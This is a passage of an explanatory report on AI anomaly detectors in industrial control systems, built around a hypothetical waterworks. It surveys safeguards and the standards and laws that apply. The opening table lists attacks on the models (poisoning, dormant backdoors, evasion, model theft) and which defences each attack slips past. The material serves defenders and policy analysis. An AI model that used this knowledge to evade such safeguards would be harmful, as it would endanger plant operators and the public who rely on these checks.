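| Manual operation | Loss of any or all models | Long outages; too few trained staff | Staff time |
| Signed model and secure start-up | Tampered files and updates | Models corrupted before signing | 64 bytes; under a second per check |
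| Component inventory | Supplier problems, once known | Undiscovered backdoors | Office work only |
| Retraining checks | Broad poisoning | Targeted poisoning; backdoors | Office work only |
| Staged updates with rollback | Faulty updates | Backdoors that stay inactive | A second copy of the model |
| Drift alarm | Gradual or sudden change in the plant | Replayed readings | One stored number |
| Adversarial training | Attack methods used in training | New methods | None when running; retraining |
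| Ensemble | Evasion that fools a minority of the models | Evasion that fools most of them | Memory and time for each model |
| Input filter | Inconsistent or unusual inputs | Valid traffic; replayed readings | Time on every input; more false alarms |

Model theft and energy exhaustion need separate safeguards. A device can encrypt its stored model, and a detector that raises alarms without blocking traffic reveals fewer of its decisions to outsiders trying to copy it. A sensor that accepts messages only at set times is harder for an attacker to keep awake, but it will also receive genuine commands late.

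At the waterworks, the first steps would be to close the modem, change the default passwords and fit the low-level switch, before any change to the model. Signed updates and the staged replay test would come next because they need very little memory. An ensemble on the gateway could wait until someone tests one on similar hardware against an attacker who knows it is there.

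## Which standards and laws apply, and what do they leave out?

Most documents specific to AI in industrial plants are voluntary, and most binding rules cover cybersecurity in general. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, but its requirements for detectors that protect critical infrastructure start only in December 2027. None of these texts limits how many events a learned detector may miss or how many false alarms it may raise.

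### The joint guidance on AI in OT

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published guidance based on four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it, govern and test it, and keep oversight and a way to fail safely. Under the first principle, owners should agree with the vendor and installer on who is responsible for what, and operators should learn to check a model's output against other sensors and what they see and hear themselves. Under the second, owners should ask whether an established tool already meets the need. At the hypothetical waterworks, that would mean trying the fixed-rule alarm and a mass-balance equation before a neural network.

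The owner should first test the model on separate equipment and move it to the working plant only after it has done well in those tests. The owner should also set a performance level below which the plant returns to its ordinary controls, and include attacks on the AI in the plant's incident plan.

One of the more specific recommendations is that owners limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person takes part in the decision (a "human in the loop"). The waterworks' detectors comply because they can only write to a log or raise an alarm. If the owner let the process detector stop the pump, an operator could approve each stop by phone within a few minutes. That delay would matter little, since the water takes 80 minutes to reach the rim after a failed stop. At a level crossing, where seconds matter, waiting for approval would remove most of the benefit of automatic control.

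The agencies also prefer that a plant push data out to an AI system, so that the system has no standing connection into the plant network. The waterworks does not meet this recommendation, because engineers also send settings to the controller through the gateway that receives its readings.

Vendors should disclose where their products contain AI, where the models run, and any sign that the AI can give bad advice or act wrongly. Buyers should ask for a list of software components, control over whether the vendor may train on their data, and a way to turn off the AI features. They should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection.

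The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because such models can invent plausible but false information. A small process detector does not invent text, but the agencies also doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself.

All of this is voluntary. The guidance creates no legal duties, and it acknowledges that current AI standards are mostly designed for office-type computing.

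### NIST's unfinished profiles

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, covers all kinds of AI. In April 2026, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a version for infrastructure operators. One of its examples closely resembles the process detector. It is a plant-monitoring system that its owners have hardened against hostile inputs and watch for conditions in which they have not verified it. The planned profile is also meant to cover old equipment, widely scattered sites, fail-safe operation and the supply chain.

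This list matches many of the weaknesses that researchers have found in learned detectors, but so far it is only a plan. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invited operators to join a group that would comment on drafts. On 30 September 2026, the draft open for comment on NIST's AI programme page was a general framework for evaluating AI systems.

A second NIST project is further along but less specific to plants. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, often called the Cyber AI Profile, set out three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A learned detector falls under the first two, because it is an AI system used for defence that must itself be secured. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to use them in a first full public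 draft.

The framework is also due for revision. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change, which have little bearing on detectors in critical infrastructure. In April 2026 the infrastructure project was still building on the 2023 version, and at the end of September NIST's programme page listed no newer edition.

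NIST has changed "AI" to "super intelligence", following an executive order of 29 September 2026 to all federal agencies, so operators may need to search for both terms to find current US guidance.

### Which detectors the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). It gives water-pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity.

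The waterworks' network detector, which looks for intruders, is therefore not in the high-risk class, but the process detector probably is, because its owner uses it to warn of an overflow or a dry reservoir.

The law is less certain than the pressure example suggests. A law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, lists six kinds of safety function, including detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, but excludes systems that merely inform or support people. A vendor could argue that an alarm is excluded because it only informs the operator. But an alarm about an imminent flood probably does count as protecting people, since pressure monitors also work by informing somebody. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the guidelines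 are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for convenience or better performance do not qualify. The definition also covers a component whose failure endangers people or property, so the rules may still apply to a flood detector that a vendor labels "pump optimisation".

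#### Duties and dates

The provider, usually the vendor, will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and build in logging and human oversight. It must also state the system's accuracy and make it suitably resistant to attacks such as poisoning and evasion. The deployer, here the utility, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs.

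These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure detectors, 16 months later than lawmakers first planned. Until then, the Act mainly requires the waterworks to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it sets no minimum level of knowledge. Providers of infrastructure detectors will check their own compliance, because the Act requires outside assessors mainly for biometric systems and AI in certain regulated products.

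Providers also lack most of the standards that would show them how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the matching duty.

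Detectors built into regulated products follow a separate route, whose rules apply from 2 August 2028. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* includes radio equipment among these products. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of this group, so a camera that stops a factory machine when a person steps inside the fence will mainly come under machinery law. The Commission must add AI requirements to that law by 2 August 2028.

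### European rules for devices and operators

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including the waterworks' gateway, modem and controller. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, new products must also have secure default settings and receive security updates. Attackers in Poland used default passwords, so the requirement for secure default settings could matter more to a small utility than any rule about models.

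NIS2, an EU directive on the security of essential services, applies to operators rather than products. It covers energy, transport and drinking water, generally for organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in both turnover and assets. They must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident. Countries had to write these duties into national law by October 2024, and several missed the deadline.

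Security rules under the Radio Equipment Directive have applied to wireless devices since 1 August 2025. Internet-connected radio equipment must not harm the network, and devices that handle personal data or money must meet further requirements. The Commission accepted the supporting standard, EN 18031, with restrictions. For example, a manufacturer cannot rely on it alone if users can choose not to set a password. The rules cover the gateway's cellular modem but barely address the accuracy of the models behind it.

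### Technical standards and the US grid rule

IEC 62443, which supplies the zone method used in the risk assessment, also has parts on how suppliers should develop products and what security functions components need. Those requirements cover areas such as logins, updates and protected communications, so a gateway running a badly trained model can still meet them.

ETSI, a European standards body, has one standard for connected consumer devices and another for AI. EN 303 645 bans default passwords shared across devices and calls for a way to report flaws and for software to be kept updated. It is useful for a consumer camera on a plant network, but it was not designed for industrial controllers. EN 304 223 sets 13 security principles for AI from design to retirement, including protecting data and models and monitoring in use. CISA's guidance lists the specification that preceded EN 304 223.

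ISO/IEC 27090 is a planned international guide to threats against AI systems, such as poisoning and model theft. It was a draft in 2025, so buyers should check its status if a vendor cites it.

In June 2025 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved CIP-015-1, a binding rule for the high-voltage grid. Utilities must collect traffic from inside the protected networks of their most important systems, detect unusual activity and evaluate it. They have until October 2028 to comply at control centres and until October 2030 at other covered sites. The rule will probably increase demand for network detectors, but it does not require detectors to use machine learning.

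| Document | Scope | Binding? | Status in December 2026 | What it means for a learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from CISA and partners | AI in OT | Voluntary | Published December 2025 | Human in the loop for control; data pushed out; vendor disclosure; fallback |
| NIST infrastructure profile | AI in critical infrastructure | Voluntary | Announced April 2026, in development | Planned advice on hostile inputs, old equipment and fail-safe operation |
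| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity and AI in any organisation | Voluntary | Preliminary draft of December 2025 | Protect the model; know the limits of AI as a defence |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | All AI | Voluntary | 2023 edition; revision pending | Identify, measure and manage risks |
| EU AI Act | Safety components of listed infrastructure | Binding | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Data quality, logs, oversight, stated accuracy, resistance to attack |
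| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Digital products | Binding on manufacturers | Reporting since September 2026; other main duties from December 2027 | Secure and updated software on the device |
| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large operators | Binding through national law | In force; some countries were late | Detector included in general cyber risk management |
| EU radio equipment rules | Wireless devices | Binding on manufacturers | Applied since August 2025 | Covers the modem, not the model |
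| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | Published in parts | Zones, security levels, secure development |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Consumer IoT | Voluntary | Published | No shared default passwords; updates |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI models and systems | Voluntary | Published | Security from design to retirement |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threats to AI systems | Voluntary guidance | Draft in 2025; check for a final edition | Advice on poisoning, evasion and model theft |
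| CIP-015-1 | High-impact grid systems and some medium-impact ones | Binding in the US | Compliance from October 2028 | Detect and evaluate unusual traffic by any method |

### The reservoir in the United States

Suppose the station is one of ten similar stations owned by a US utility, each supplying 720 cubic metres a day. At about 310 litres per person a day, a typical US figure for home use, the utility serves roughly 23,000 people.

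America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires a water system of this size to assess its risks every five years, including those to its computers and automated controls. The latest assessment was due by 30 June 2026, and an updated emergency plan is due within six months of the assessment. The utility certifies to the Environmental Protection Agency that it has done the work but does not submit the assessment. Both detectors belong in the assessment as automated systems, but the law does not require testing them.

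If the utility had only this one station, it would serve about 2,300 people. The law covers systems that serve more than 3,300, so even this duty would not apply.

The grid rule doesn't apply to a waterworks. The rest is voluntary, and the joint guidance gives the utility the most to do. The utility could remove the gateway's ability to change the controller's settings, write the vendor disclosures into its next contract, and log the detector's decisions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell them from an operator's actions.

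### The reservoir in the European Union

Suppose the ten stations belong to a European utility with 80 staff. NIS2 covers the utility, so it must report an intrusion that cuts off the town's water to the national authorities within a day. Its gateway supplier already has to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. A one-station utility with six employees would usually fall outside NIS2, though its country could choose to include it.

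From December 2027, the process detector in the gateway would probably be high-risk under the AI Act, while the network detector in the same gateway would not. If the vendor sold the process detector only for cybersecurity and the utility used it to guard against overflows, that change of purpose can make the utility the provider under the Act, responsible for the paperwork a vendor would otherwise handle. The same could happen if the utility trained the detector itself and put it into service under its own name.

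A vendor that lawfully sold at least one unit of a detector before December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. These authorities may include a waterworks that a town council runs directly.

The European Union's text does not settle whether retraining counts as a significant change to a design. A cautious vendor might therefore avoid retraining an old, drifting model for fear of losing the exemption, and the utility would keep a detector that no longer recognises when a pump's status is misreported.

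### Gaps

#### No numbers

In the joint guidance's generator example, the owner wants 25% less downtime and no more than 80% use of the network's capacity, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state, but sets no figure.

When faults are rare, a detector's stated accuracy can be nearly meaningless, because a detector that never raises an alarm also scores close to 100%. A regulator could object to such a figure, but the standards that would specify which measure providers should report are still unfinished.

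There is a reasonable case against one fixed limit, because ten false alarms a week are harmless if they are only logged but intolerable if each one stops a pump. Rules could vary the limit with the use, as functional safety standards do. Until they do, a utility can specify in its purchase contract the maximum number of false alarms a week at its station and the minimum number of staged faults the detector must catch.

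#### Old equipment

New rules mostly apply to new products. A controller sold in 2026 could still be running in 2040, but the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act will not cover it unless someone substantially modifies it. The Act's duty to report exploited flaws does cover older products, so owners may learn of a weakness that the manufacturer has no duty to fix. NIST's planned profile would address old equipment, but it would only offer advice.

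#### Suppliers' models

The joint guidance relies on buyers to demand information. A national grid operator can insist on it, but a town waterworks buying ten gateways probably can't. The AI Act is stronger because it requires component suppliers to give the provider of a high-risk system the necessary information under a written agreement. The Digital Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. Most free and open-source components are exempt from the rule, although they can also carry backdoors.

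#### Overlapping duties

One attack can require several reports. If an intruder used a flaw in the gateway to silence the process detector and empty the reservoir, the utility would report the incident under NIS2 and the gateway's manufacturer would report the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act. Once the high-risk rules apply, the detector's provider might also have to report under the AI Act, within two to 15 days depending on the harm. Much of the reporting work would fall in the first day, when a small utility needs its staff to operate the pumps.

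European lawmakers have removed some duplication. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap. The Commission can also relax AI Act duties that repeat product law, but only for AI in regulated products, which excludes a detector that is high-risk because it protects a water supply.

### More rules or fewer?

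Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (*Load-Bearing*, Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026) argue that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to manage the risks. They see few guardrails, which they blame partly on reflexive opposition to regulation. They mainly compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet without enough protection and then spent decades dealing with the consequences. They want governments and companies to act while changes are still affordable, before AI replaces the people who could step in when it fails.

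The unlisted modems behind many of the July 2026 attacks on US water systems support the point about timing. The claim about speed applies less to waterworks, because WaterWorld's survey found hardly any AI there. Rules are therefore less urgent for small water utilities, but also cheaper to introduce, because few detectors would need replacing.

Arguments against more rules come mainly from Europe. In the essay *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the Digital Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave Brussels more time. EU lawmakers accepted part of this criticism, writing that delays in standards and in establishing national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

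Paperwork also costs small users more per station. If documenting a high-risk detector cost a hypothetical €200,000, a vendor supplying 200 stations would add €1,000 to the price of each. A utility that trained its own detector for ten stations would pay €20,000 for each, and might decide not to use one. A detector that catches stuck sensors makes dry reservoirs rarer, so a rule that discourages utilities from using a good detector can also reduce safety.

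The objection is weaker for this station because the utility has an alternative. The AI Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would probably exclude a mass-balance equation with a fixed threshold and a cumulative-sum test. In several of the experiments described earlier, physical equations outperformed neural networks. Where no simple rule detects the hazard, as with a person lying on a level crossing, the extra cost pays for evidence that the owner would need anyway.

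Defenders of the Omnibus can reply that it gives providers time to comply without removing the duties. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy professor Philip Haynes, presents the delay as part of a debate over how to balance innovation and competitiveness against public protection. But the delay also lets detectors sold before December 2027 stay in service under the old rules for as long as their design stays the same.

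American proposals put more weight on basic security. In November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. They include stronger baseline cybersecurity and more AI-based defence in OT, which could benefit the group's members. In *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026), technology and policy experts urged AI developers and infrastructure operators to cooperate more closely. Cooperation could speed up warnings about new attacks, but small utilities would still need to find staff to act on them.

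For US waterworks, a modest set of binding security requirements would probably do more good than a detailed AI law. Utilities could be required to close exposed modems, change default passwords and keep a tested way to run the plant by hand. These measures protect a plant whether or not it has a learned detector, and they do not depend on unfinished AI standards. A short rule for detectors could then require the owner to record what each one is allowed to do, how often it raises false alarms at that site, and what protects the plant when it fails.
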